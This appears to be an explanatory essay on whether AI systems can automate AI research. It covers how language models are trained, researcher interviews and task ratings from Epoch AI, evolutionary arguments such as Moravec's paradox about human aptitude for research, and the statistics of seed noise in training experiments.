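# Automating AI Research: Why the Work May Be Especially Hard for Humans, and Whether AI Systems Can Take It Over

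## The tasks that make up AI research

Artificial intelligence research is the work of finding better ways to build, train and test AI systems. Much of it now concerns large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text and computer code. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now hand parts of it to the models. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop run by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that this use is growing as the models improve, but that there is no consensus on how far it will go.

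People tend to guess how hard a job will be for a machine from how hard they find it themselves, so the question of whether machines can take over AI research is connected to whether the work is unusually hard for humans. According to *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), AI researchers who answer surveys about automation mostly place their own occupation among the harder ones to automate fully. That ranking could be wrong if people find the work hard for reasons that do not apply to machines. AI research also includes quite different activities, and the answer may differ from one to the next.

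### How companies train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. The weights start out random, so the predictions are useless at first. Training repeatedly compares the predictions with real text and adjusts the weights to make the predictions a little better each time.

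The measure of error is the loss. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −log *p*, and the loss on a whole text of *N* tokens is the average:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of log 4, about 1.39. At one half the loss is 0.69, and at complete certainty it is zero. For each batch of text the computer works out the gradient, *g*, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The optimiser is the rule that turns the gradient into new weights. The simplest version is

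w ← w − η × g

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Optimisers in real use add refinements, such as averaging the gradient over recent steps. Since a model can partly memorise the text it trains on, researchers judge it by its validation loss, the same average on text kept out of training.

Someone who wants a better model can change the data, the architecture, the optimiser or its settings, or the post-training. Changing the data means changing which texts go in, how strictly they are filtered, and in what proportions they are mixed. The architecture is the form of the model's function, such as how it draws on earlier tokens when predicting the next. Post-training comes after the first long run on ordinary text and makes the model more useful or capable. It commonly uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training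 makes the successful kind more likely. The first long run could draw on the entire internet, but people must construct most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Developers began with mathematics problems because those are easy to grade.

### One small project

In an invented but ordinary example, a team's standard recipe holds the learning rate steady for the first 80% of a training run and then lowers it evenly to zero. A researcher looking through old logs sees that the loss falls fastest in that last stretch, which raises the question of whether the stretch is too short. The idea is to start lowering the rate at 60% instead. Building it takes a few lines of code and a check that the program does what the researcher meant. The baseline, the existing method that the new one must beat, is the old recipe with the same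 model size, data and compute (computing work).

The researcher trains a small model with each version. Say the baseline finishes with a validation loss of 3.280 and the new schedule with 3.274. The difference of 0.006 means that the new model gives the right token about 0.6% more probability on average. This might be a real gain or seed noise, since two runs of an identical recipe never finish at exactly the same loss. The researcher therefore repeats both versions from several random starting points.

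Even if the gain survives, it may have a less interesting explanation. The new schedule also lowers the average learning rate from 90% of its peak to 80%, and the old recipe's rate may simply have been too high. The researcher can test this by running the old schedule with a lower peak. If that run matches 3.274, the researcher has found a badly tuned baseline and nothing new about schedules. If it doesn't, the researcher must decide whether to test the new schedule on a much larger model, where the gain may well vanish, or use the compute for something else.

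The research loop is this cycle of choosing a question, forming an idea, building it, running experiments, interpreting them and deciding what to do next. Research judgement, or "research taste", is skill at making the choices in the loop, including knowing when a result is good enough. As Owen points out, the loop also contains smaller versions of itself. If the loss suddenly jumps halfway through a run, for example, the researcher has to guess a cause, devise a test and run it. Perhaps the program reloaded the weights after a machine failure but lost the optimiser's running averages. The researcher usually ends up fixing a bug, but occasionally the odd result is relevant to the original question.

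### What researchers told Epoch AI

Owen based this picture on one-hour interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers, conducted for the research group Epoch AI. Four of them had helped develop large language models at leading companies or in major open-source projects. The work they described fell into six activities: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Owen distinguished eight kinds of task within the first four activities and summarised how hard each seemed to automate, based on the interviews.

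| Activity | Task | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning: research directions, ideas for improvements | Harder |
| Creating hypotheses | Detailed planning: turning a direction into experiments | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering: a first working version | Easier |
| Designing experiments | Performance engineering: making it fast, or fit for large scale | Unclear |
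| Designing experiments | Debugging | Easier |
| Running experiments | Organising training across many machines | Unclear |
| Running experiments | Monitoring training runs | Easier |
| Analysing results | Working out what the results mean | Harder |

In the learning-rate project, the easier tasks are changing the code, tracking down the restart bug and monitoring the runs. The harder ones are noticing that the schedule was worth investigating and thinking of the mundane explanation.

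The easier tasks also take up most of the time. Six of the eight researchers stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, but their descriptions suggest that these tasks take little time. All eight described engineering and debugging as slow, and one put debugging at about 70% of coding time. A machine that could do only the engineering might therefore still save a lot of labour. Five of the eight thought that an agent (a language model that works in steps with tools such as a code editor) would significantly speed up AI research if it could implement and run well-defined experiments. One of these five said it would automate 60% of their time. The other three researchers expected much less, and one of them put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project".

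They disagreed just as much about the next five years. Two expected agents to write the code and run the experiments from plain-language descriptions. Four expected better assistants, with few tasks fully automated. Two expected only modest help, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an optimistic upper limit. These two also doubted that an agent able to do the sample engineering tasks would change much. They disagreed with the others partly about how quickly AI would improve and partly about which parts of research are hardest.

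One objection is that agents may be unreliable. If an agent tries a method from a paper and reports that it failed, the method may be bad or the agent may have made a mistake. Having someone check the code uses up much of the effort saved, but without a check, researchers may discard a good idea. Another objection is that writing the code is part of the thinking. One participant held that when the work is new, a researcher needs to see every implementation decision to understand what goes wrong later. This seems a strong objection to having the machine code while the person thinks, but a weaker one to a system that does both.

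Eight people is a small sample, Epoch AI found some of them through existing professional contacts, and most stressed that they had low confidence in their forecasts. Their agreement on the order, with implementation coming before planning and interpretation, probably deserves more weight than any of the percentages. Progress since then has been closer to the optimistic forecasts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is close to what the two most optimistic participants expected by 2029. But over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

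### A longer list, with ratings

Eight kinds of task are a coarse division of AI research, and most other evidence on automation comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests with automatic scores. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect how much real work AI has taken over. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed a finer list of tasks, modelled on O\*NET, a catalogue that breaks down about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. O\*NET's own entry for computer researchers is too vague to use here.

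Epoch AI's list has over sixty tasks in six categories, which OpenAI calls decide (what to work on and where to put resources), design (research ideas and engineering plans), build (code and datasets), run (training, testing and the underlying hardware), analyse, and communicate. Studying other people's work, a separate activity in the 2024 interviews, now comes under analysis. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever it thought AI would plausibly take over the parts at very different times. It also divided tasks more finely where they involve decisions that call for taste, such as whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe, because people disagree most about those.

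Each task carries a rating for how far current AI automates it:

- 0: AI adds nothing.
- 1: AI is occasionally convenient, for looking something up or polishing a text.
- 2: AI assists. It speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything.
- 3: AI collaborates. It does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the calls and joins the pieces.
- 4: AI leads. It completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and corrects.
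- 5: AI is autonomous, from start to finish, with little or no human involvement.

Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. Anthropic has since applied the scale to its internal work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August 2026, none of the measured work was rated 5, about 26% was rated 4, and over 90% was rated 3 or higher, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's own model, Claude, did the rating, so the results call for some caution.

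When OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents by Epoch AI's categories, code for research and infrastructure dominated in January 2026. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. These figures seem to fit the order that the 2024 interviews suggested, with coding at one end and planning at the other. They are weaker evidence than they look, because planning takes few words. Even an agent that did half of a team's planning might produce most of its text on other tasks.

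Any such list is also limited because it describes how people do AI research, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Some of the tasks, such as writing a memo to summarise findings, might disappear if AI systems had other ways to pass on what they had learned. AI might also advance by routes that do not resemble present research, in which case the ratings could stay low while progress sped up.

### Four degrees of automation

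The ratings apply to single tasks. Separately, it helps to distinguish four degrees of delegation, based on how large a piece of work people hand over.

With assistance, a person does the research and a model completes lines of code, answers questions or suggests the cause of an error.

In a delegated task, a person specifies the work, an agent does it, and the person judges the result. Much current use of AI follows this pattern. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it. OpenAI's research intern also fits this pattern.

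At the level of whole projects, the system receives a question, repeats the research loop as often as needed, and returns a checked result. An AI system that can do this with little or no human help is an AI researcher system. In the learning-rate example, it would have to think of the dull explanation unprompted and then decide whether the larger test was worth the compute. The step up from delegated tasks is therefore mostly planning and interpretation, which interviewees in 2024 described as harder. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

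In a fully automated research programme, AI systems also choose the questions, divide up the compute and build the results into the next model, which then continues the work. This is full recursive self-improvement. Only compute would then limit the pace of progress, according to an Anthropic essay described in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. No company has reached this point. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or pause a system.

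The self-running programme is also the oldest of the four ideas. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he observed, such a machine could design even better machines. This conclusion is hard to dispute because it follows almost directly from the definition, but for the same reason it cannot be used to predict when, or whether, anyone will build the first ultraintelligent machine.

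However, Good's definition is stronger than his conclusion requires. A machine could be worse than people at many other things, as long as it surpasses them at designing machines. How soon a machine does this depends partly on how good people are at designing machines.

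## The argument that human minds are poorly suited to AI research

Several writers think that people are rather bad at designing intelligent machines, and that the reason lies in how the human brain evolved. Their arguments differ in detail but share a core:

1. Natural selection did not shape the human brain for AI research.
2. When selection has not shaped the brain for a task, the brain does the task inefficiently, with far more effort than the task itself requires.
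3. Machines need not share this handicap.
4. So the difficulty that people have with AI research is only weak evidence that the work is difficult for machines.

The premises give only some reason to suspect that AI research is hard for people because they are badly equipped for it, rather than because it would be hard for anything. Some of the writers go further and expect machines to take over AI research before many jobs that people find easy. This prediction assumes that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, a pattern AI researchers call Moravec's paradox.

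### Moravec's paradox

By 1965, computer programs could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that the reasoning programs were about as good and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Twenty years later, two desk-sized computers at his university ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, while the only robots that could find and move the pieces were complex and unreliable.

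Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, human ancestors survived by seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for both. The reasoning that chess requires is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain is poorly organised for it. People overlook how well they see because everyone else sees just as well, and they overlooked how badly they reason because until recently they had no better reasoner to compare themselves with. In a 1997 passage reproduced in *AI: The Great Flood*, he pictured human ability as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion and social interaction on the peaks. He did not place AI research in this landscape, but by his reasoning most of it would lie well below the peaks.

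In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the pattern. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, but researchers leave many out of the discussion. Some are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and nobody finds them interesting. Others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts, and few serious researchers spend time on them. The tasks that get attention are those like football, which is a good test of progress because it is easy for people and hard for robots, and web search, which is worth investing in because it is hard for people and easy for machines. Looking only at these tasks produces a negative correlation between human and machine difficulty, whatever the full set would show.

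This seems right, and it badly weakens the case for expecting machines to take over AI research early. It weakens the modest conclusion less, because that conclusion does not require a negative correlation. But tasks that are hard for humans and machines alike are still a problem for it. People are poor at predicting share prices, probably mainly because prices are hard for anything to predict, rather than because of how humans evolved. AI research could be similar. Perhaps no mind could tell which ideas will work at large scale without trying them.

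Narayanan also points to computer vision, once a standard example of a task that is easy for people and hard for machines. Object recognition improved dramatically around 2012, thanks to newly available hardware and scientific ideas that mostly dated from the 1980s. This counts against the paradox as a rule of thumb, but less against Moravec's explanation of it. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) blamed the slow progress on computers that had run at about one million instructions per second for decades, when matching the human retina alone would take over a billion. On that account, vision was always likely to improve once researchers had enough computing power.

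Even if machines do take over AI research early, the reason may be unrelated to evolution. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* proposes instead that AI systems gain abilities in the order in which developers work on them. Between 2019 and 2023, training on broad internet data improved models across the board. Since then, developers have again been choosing what to improve, with an increasing incentive to pick skills that help with AI research. If this is correct, AI research could be among the first jobs automated even if human minds suited it perfectly.

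Some evidence also suggests that progress is less uneven than talk of a paradox implies. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used more than 17,000 evaluations by workers to study AI performance on over 3,000 text-based job tasks. They found little evidence that abilities surge abruptly on small sets of tasks. They were studying how suddenly progress happens, so this is not the test that Narayanan asks for. But if abilities rise together across all text-based work, evolutionary history can't explain much about the order in which AI masters those tasks.

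### What natural selection could build

Because the pattern is in doubt, the argument has to rest on its premises. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, gives the fullest recent defence of the claim that selection did not shape the brain for AI research. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) argues that the brain does a task extremely well only if the task meets two conditions. The task must be old, because selection is slow. Even in laboratory bacteria, a trait as valuable as antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to spread through most of the population. Doing the task better must also have made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Communication, for example, is old, but being good at it helps an animal little if its companions are bad at it, so selection improved it only weakly for most of its history. Research fails both conditions,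 because it is new and has probably never had much direct effect on how many children people have.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who made a similar case much earlier, argued in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) that selection in each generation is limited and must be divided among all the traits that vary. He put the age of modern humans at 50,000 to 100,000 years, which he considered long enough for selection to make an existing trait somewhat stronger or weaker, but hardly long enough to build a complicated new one.

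Erdil also argues that the genome is too small to store the strength of every synapse, or connection between nerve cells, in the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so at one byte each, their strengths would take up 100 terabytes. The genome has about 3 billion letters, which at two bits each come to 750 megabytes. (Erdil puts it at about 400 megabytes, which doesn't affect the argument.) Storing the synapse strengths would therefore take more than 100,000 times the genome's capacity, and people share a significant part of the genome with plants, which have no brains.

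So the genome cannot hold the brain's "weights", even in a highly compressed form. It can specify the brain's general layout, the method by which it learns, and some basic instincts. Everything else comes from learning during a lifetime. Erdil estimates how much computation that involves. If each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, and a person reaches the age of 30 after about 10⁹ seconds:

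10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations

According to Erdil, the leading AI systems of 2024 already used more computation than this, and far more data, so they would have been superhuman if their learning methods had been as good as the brain's. The brain must therefore have better methods for at least some tasks, and he expects those tasks to be the old and valuable ones, such as seeing and moving.

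The limit on the genome makes the argument more precise but also complicates it. If selection could only improve the way the brain learns, an improvement that arose because it helped people see or make tools might also help them do research. Narayanan similarly suggests that "abstract" reasoning may not be a separate skill, since it builds on what animal brains have learned to do over hundreds of millions of years. A programmer who asks what changed just before a program broke and a hunter who works out where an animal went may be using much the same ability.

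Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, also considers this possibility in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (2025). He writes that evolution prepared people to make primitive tools and live in complicated social groups, but he thinks it is not obvious that these are much like scientific research. It isn't obvious that they are very different, either, since selection may well have acted on some of the abilities that AI research uses, though surely not on AI research itself.

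### Multiplication and chess

The next premise is that brains are inefficient at tasks they did not evolve to do. Newman's clearest example is multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers, which is not a difficult task but one that people are terrible at. The method taught in school requires multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes a million small products, and then adding up the results. Someone who did one product a second without sleeping would need more than eleven days for the products alone, and would almost certainly make mistakes. A cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of such numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime.

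Computers have a smaller advantage over people in chess. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but only by two games to one with three draws, and it needed 480 specially designed chips. Today the free program Stockfish runs on a laptop and would easily beat Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best player in history. But Newman notes that even the best chess programs cannot do a human lifetime's work in a second. He thinks this is because chess involves strategic patterns that brains handle reasonably well, although it also rewards exploring thousands of separate lines of play, which brains do badly. Computers overtook people largely by brute force. Modern versions of Stockfish combine this with a neural network, which gives them something closer to judgement.

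Moravec's estimates make it possible to put rough numbers on the contrast. One can define the brain's efficiency at a task as

efficiency = power of the smallest computer that matches a person ÷ power of the whole brain

In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) rated the brain at 100 million MIPS, where one MIPS is a million instructions a second. He put human ability at general calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, which gives an efficiency of less than one part in 100 trillion. Deep Blue's chess chips were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, so Kasparov's efficiency at chess was about 1/30, which Moravec thought hardly anyone else could match. His method sets the efficiency for vision at about 1, because he estimated the brain's power by scaling up from the retina.

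These figures are crude, but the gap between arithmetic and chess is too large for corrections to matter much. They also show that the brain's material does not explain its poor arithmetic. Moravec estimates that when someone calculates by hand, tens of billions of nerve cells together barely process one digit a second. If the same tissue were rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it could do a trillion a second.

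The formula is hard to apply to AI research because it depends on the smallest computer that can match a person, and nobody knows how small that is until someone has written a good program. Kasparov's 1/30 compares him with the software of 1997, and it would be lower against modern software. Before chess programs existed, nobody could have calculated it. There is still no machine to compare people with for AI research as a whole, so only indirect evidence can show whether it falls between multiplication and chess or beyond chess.

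### The gap between ordinary and outstanding researchers

Erdil suggests one such piece of evidence, the gap between the median person and the best people at a task. Selection tends to remove variation in traits it acts on strongly. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as anyone else's, but some people might be ten times as productive as others in mathematical research for genetic reasons. A large gap between people with the same amount of training would therefore suggest that selection has done little to improve the skill. Researchers often say that the best in their field are far ahead of the typical, and this is one of Erdil's reasons for expecting machines to take over AI research early. He expects the same of software engineering, arts such as writing novels and composing music, and substantial parts of senior management.

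A calculation in Yudkowsky's paper helps explain why evolved abilities might vary so little. If an eye needed five independent genes, for the retina, the lens and so on, and a fifth of the population carried each one, only one person in 5⁵, or 3,125, would have a complete eye. Complicated biological machinery can work reliably only if nearly everyone has all the parts. A skill that depends directly on such machinery, such as recognising a cat, should therefore be nearly universal.

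But a large gap between researchers can have other causes. Research involves several steps, and advantages at each step multiply. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of six steps, from choosing the question to presenting the answer, would produce about 11 times as much (1.5⁶). A tenfold difference in results can therefore come from ordinary differences in ability. Successful researchers also tend to get more compute, better colleagues and more credit for shared work, which widens the gap further. Some researchers have also had more practice than others, which is why Erdil wants to hold training time constant, but informal comparisons rarely do.

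The size of the gap between people also depends on how performance is measured. Nearly everyone can draw a box around a cat correctly, so the best person can't be ten times better, but research has no such ceiling. Some skills that rely on old abilities also show large gaps. Professional footballers, for example, are far better at football than most people, even though running and kicking are not new. Erdil admits that the method doesn't always work well and treats it as one signal among many. It seems a weak signal for AI research, because much of the evidence for the gap is anecdotal and several of its likely causes have nothing to do with selection.

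The gap may still be evidence of room for improvement. Newman takes the achievements of people like Einstein as a sign that greater achievements are possible. If some people really are much more skilled than the typical researcher, rather than luckier or better funded, then typical human performance cannot be close to the limit, whatever causes the difference in skill.

### A missing sense for code

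Yudkowsky argued that human minds are inefficient at programming because they have no equivalent of the visual cortex for code. The visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, picks out edges, shapes and objects without conscious effort. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a painter who is blind, lacks even a visual cortex, and has to draw a picture one pixel at a time. He thought this made human programs fragile, and that an AI with a sense for code might surpass human programmers while its general intelligence was still fairly primitive.

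He had described this sense two years earlier in *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000). Someone reading a program that plays tic-tac-toe works out line by line that one part is a loop and another a search through possible moves. In a longer program, the reader soon loses track of the code itself and starts to reason from memories of what each part is supposed to do. Many bugs are differences between what the code is supposed to do and what it does. An AI with a sense for code would perceive all the lines and their larger structure together, up to the limits of its working memory. One way to build this sense would be to run each line on perhaps a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones, so that the AI could see how the line actually behaves. The sense would only perceive code, and other parts of the AI would have to supply the concepts and goals needed to write it.

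When Yudkowsky (2008) repeated the comparison in *Hard Takeoff*, a reader replied that acquired skill matters more than a special sense, since neither painting with a brush nor a musician's analytical ear is natural. This reply is only partly convincing, because painters need training but also constantly use their eyes. Yudkowsky's own discussion of chess supports it better. He wrote in 2000 that Kasparov had no special sense for chess, only a visual cortex and extremely powerful concepts he had formed about the positions he saw. These were enough for Kasparov to win a game against Deep Blue.

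J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, gave a longer answer in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex*, arguing that people become better programmers by finding new ideas and building tools. He illustrated this with an old joke about a programmer who wrote thousands of lines of working code every day until he learned about loops, which are instructions to repeat lines and would have made most of his code unnecessary. Hall had punched his own first 10,000 lines into paper cards. Later, with the same brain, he could do in a few lines what had once taken a whole box of cards. He saw no reason why improving ideas and tools should work less well than redesigning the brain.

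This is a good objection to treating inefficiency as fixed. People are no better at long multiplication than they were in 1900, but they do much more of it because they have calculators. The same could hold for AI research, and the relevant comparison may be between a machine working alone and a person with excellent tools. Still, tools help most with the parts of a task that people can hand over completely. Someone has to understand the rest, and Yudkowsky's complaint about human programmers was that they lose track of what their code does.

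Hall also doubted that a special sense would be enough. He argued that programming is just about the hardest thing people do and needs general intelligence. Computers are obviously better at detailed bookkeeping, but that doesn't mean they are better at the conceptually difficult part, which includes inventing representations and understanding the program's subject. To improve itself significantly, an AI would have to outdo a whole industry of clever specialists.

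Later events fit Hall's view a little better. The language models that now write much of the code at AI companies learned to program from large amounts of text, along with many other skills, and did not need a purpose-built module for perceiving code. They have also taken over more of the coding than of the high-level planning, which roughly fits Hall's distinction. But Yudkowsky was right that an AI could become very useful at programming before it could do everything else a person can.

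### Which parts of AI research are like multiplication?

AI research includes work that resembles multiplication, such as the many small adjustments to a model's weights during training. Computers have always done this work, so people don't think of it as part of the researcher's job. What people now call AI research is largely the work that remains once computers do the arithmetic, which is a reason not to expect many other examples.

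Of the remaining tasks, monitoring experiments probably fits the argument best. No person can watch hundreds of loss curves all night without getting bored, but a program can. Reading other people's work also partly fits. In 2024 Erdil noted that many language models could read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately, which no person can do. Judging which papers are worth building on is a separate matter.

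Writing and debugging code looks more like chess. The rules are exact, there are many possible moves, and a test can often show at once whether a move worked. Making a program faster is especially chess-like, because running time is a clear score and a machine can try thousands of versions. But deciding how to organise a large program requires judging how people will want to change it later. The researchers Owen interviewed considered engineering more automatable than coming up with ideas, and its resemblance to chess may be one reason.

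Planning experiments also resembles chess, in that the researcher has to think ahead and choose among many options. According to Moravec, computer chess rose from the bottom of the human range to the top in forty years thanks to a handful of good ideas, better records of openings and endings, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of alternative lines that machines could explore. But exploring another line of play takes very little computation, whereas testing a new learning-rate schedule means training a model. A team can try fifty schedules on a small model but perhaps only one on the largest, and the results from the small model may not hold for the largest. Brute force therefore cannot make up for poor judgement to the same extent as in chess.

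Interpreting results and choosing research directions resemble multiplication even less. Unlike a chess player, a researcher has to decide what would count as success, and may wait years to learn whether a direction was a good one. These activities belong among the abilities that machines still lack, which Newman describes as "squishier" and harder to measure. People may be bad at them too, because someone who sees the outcome of only a few large decisions in a career has little chance to learn from mistakes. But that problem comes from slow feedback, and a machine would face it as well.

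Communication is a mixed case. Language is a fairly new skill by evolutionary standards, and machines have learned to write fluently. But persuading colleagues to share scarce compute is a form of social interaction, which Moravec ranked among humans' strongest abilities.

AI research seems to include a few tasks like multiplication, many like chess, and some that are less orderly than either. If chess is a guide, machines can become much better than people at the chess-like tasks, but only after decades of effort and by a smaller margin than in arithmetic. In 2025, Newman was unsure whether language models were still improving at judgement or mainly applying a single earlier leap to new tasks. He thought that if their judgement kept improving, even tasks that require a lot of it might come to look like chess. He saw no evidence that people are close to the limit of how cleverly anyone can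 manage a research programme.

### Handicaps that machines do have

AI systems did not evolve as humans did, so they need not share the weaknesses that evolution left in people, though they may have others. Erdil named a shortage of high-quality data as the one obstacle to early automation of the reasoning in AI research. Models can learn from the enormous amount of code that software engineers have put online, but there are far fewer researchers, and published papers leave out most of the thinking and the failed attempts. He expected developers could probably get around this by paying people to produce examples and by having AI systems generate more.

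A model that learns from such examples may also pick up human weaknesses, such as choosing poor questions or tuning baselines badly. Chess programs can avoid this because the rules determine who has won, however strange the moves. According to Narayanan, a lack of verifiers, meaning automatic tests that score a proposed solution, may be what limits reasoning. A program can play millions of games of chess and find out immediately which ones it won, but it cannot write millions of legal arguments and get equally fast and accurate verdicts on them. Some AI research has a good verifier, such as validation loss, but no such test exists for whether a research direction is promising.

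Computers' speed advantage may not carry over to AI research either. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) estimated that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at longer tasks such as compiling a research report. He expected the advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on tasks to which the brain is better suited. If AI research includes many such tasks, a machine that can do it might not, at first, be dramatically faster or cheaper than a person.

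Erdil also limited his argument: he had expected machines to take over the abstract reasoning in AI research early, but that is only part of the job. In 2025 he wrote that real research takes place in messy surroundings, and that thinking of it only as writing code and reasoning about results leaves out many details. He concluded that automating the whole job should not be much easier than automating remote work in general.

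Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* supports the same view with a list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. By its rough classification, only six of them require only abstract reasoning, and just one of those six is among the five most important tasks. Medical science is an imperfect comparison for AI research, since training a language model doesn't involve handling toxic materials or preparing tissue samples. But the essay also says that research depends on working with other people and keeping a complex project on course for a long time, and AI research has those requirements too.

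This shows that being free of the human handicap may not be enough for machines, not that they must share it. If the argument is sound, AI research could be done much better than people do it, and people's struggles with the work are no reason to think that machines can't do it better. But it doesn't follow that any present system can. Newman points out that a racing car is faster than a cheetah. That speed was possible long before anyone had built a car, but the possibility alone didn't help anyone travel faster.

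The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby argued that a chess machine could surpass the people who made it, and some machines certainly have surpassed their makers. How much room machines have to do this in AI research depends on how badly people do it now. Evolutionary theory only hints at the answer, but human researchers' mistakes, including published results that others could not reproduce, are more direct evidence.

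## What the record of human AI research shows

Human researchers have published many improvements to AI training methods that shrank or vanished when someone else tested them. This record seems to support the idea that people are bad at AI research, but it doesn't show why. Experiments can mislead any researcher, human or machine, when the results are noisy, depend on many choices, are too expensive to reproduce, or hold only for small models. People can make these problems worse through carelessness, wishful thinking or bad incentives, and only this human contribution supports the argument that AI research is especially hard for humans.

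### How many runs a small gain requires

Seed noise between runs of the same recipe comes from the random starting weights and usually also from the order of the data. Let σ be its standard deviation, and δ the true gain of a new method over the baseline. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The standard calculation gives

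runs per method ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The factor of 2 accounts for noise in both methods, the 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real gain. With the illustrative values σ = 0.0013 and δ = 0.001 in validation loss, the formula gives about 27 runs of each method, or 54 in all. Detecting a gain half as large would take four times as many runs.

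Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that even a small improvement in loss can save a lot of compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the compute needed to reach it. At that rate, lowering a loss of 3.28 by 0.001 is equivalent to saving about 0.6% of the compute, which hardly matters alone but would add up over dozens of such gains.

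Real seed noise varies a good deal with the model and the data. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) estimates it at 0.0027 for one well-tuned recipe. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives 0.0082 for a model with 300 million weights trained on only 200 million tokens. The invented learning-rate project, where the loss went from 3.280 to 3.274, shows how much this matters:

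| Seed noise (σ) | Runs per method to detect a gain of 0.006 | Runs per method to detect a gain of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0013 (illustrative) | 1 | 27 |
| 0.0027 (OpenEuroLLM) | 4 | 115 |
| 0.0082 (*Pre-training under infinite compute*) | 30 | about 1,050 |

So the same result could be almost conclusive in one laboratory and nearly worthless in another. (The formula is a bit optimistic when the number of runs is very small.)

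*Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares a new design with the standard transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, using the same three seeds for both. The new design's loss was lower by 0.0047 and 0.0064 with two of the seeds, but higher by 0.0011 with the other. Anyone who had run only that last seed would have concluded that the idea didn't work. In models about twice as large, the new design's loss was lower by more than 0.02 with both seeds tried.

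Post-training can be even noisier. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), given the noise in its experiments, it would take about 100 runs of each method to establish a gain of two percentage points from reinforcement learning, and 16 runs of each to establish a gain of five points. Almost no one does 100 runs, even though many published gains are around two points.

### The best of twenty useless ideas

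Researchers usually test more than one idea. Suppose a team runs 20 variants of a recipe once each, and none of them makes any difference. If the results are normally distributed, the best of the 20 will beat the mean by about 1.87σ on average. If σ is again 0.0013, that variant will appear to lower the loss by about 0.0024. These figures are also illustrative, but in this example luck alone produces an apparent gain more than twice as large as the one the team would have needed 54 runs to detect.

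The team can correct for this by running the winner again with new seeds, and on average the apparent gain will disappear. A few more runs add little work to the 20 already done, so skipping them is an avoidable mistake.

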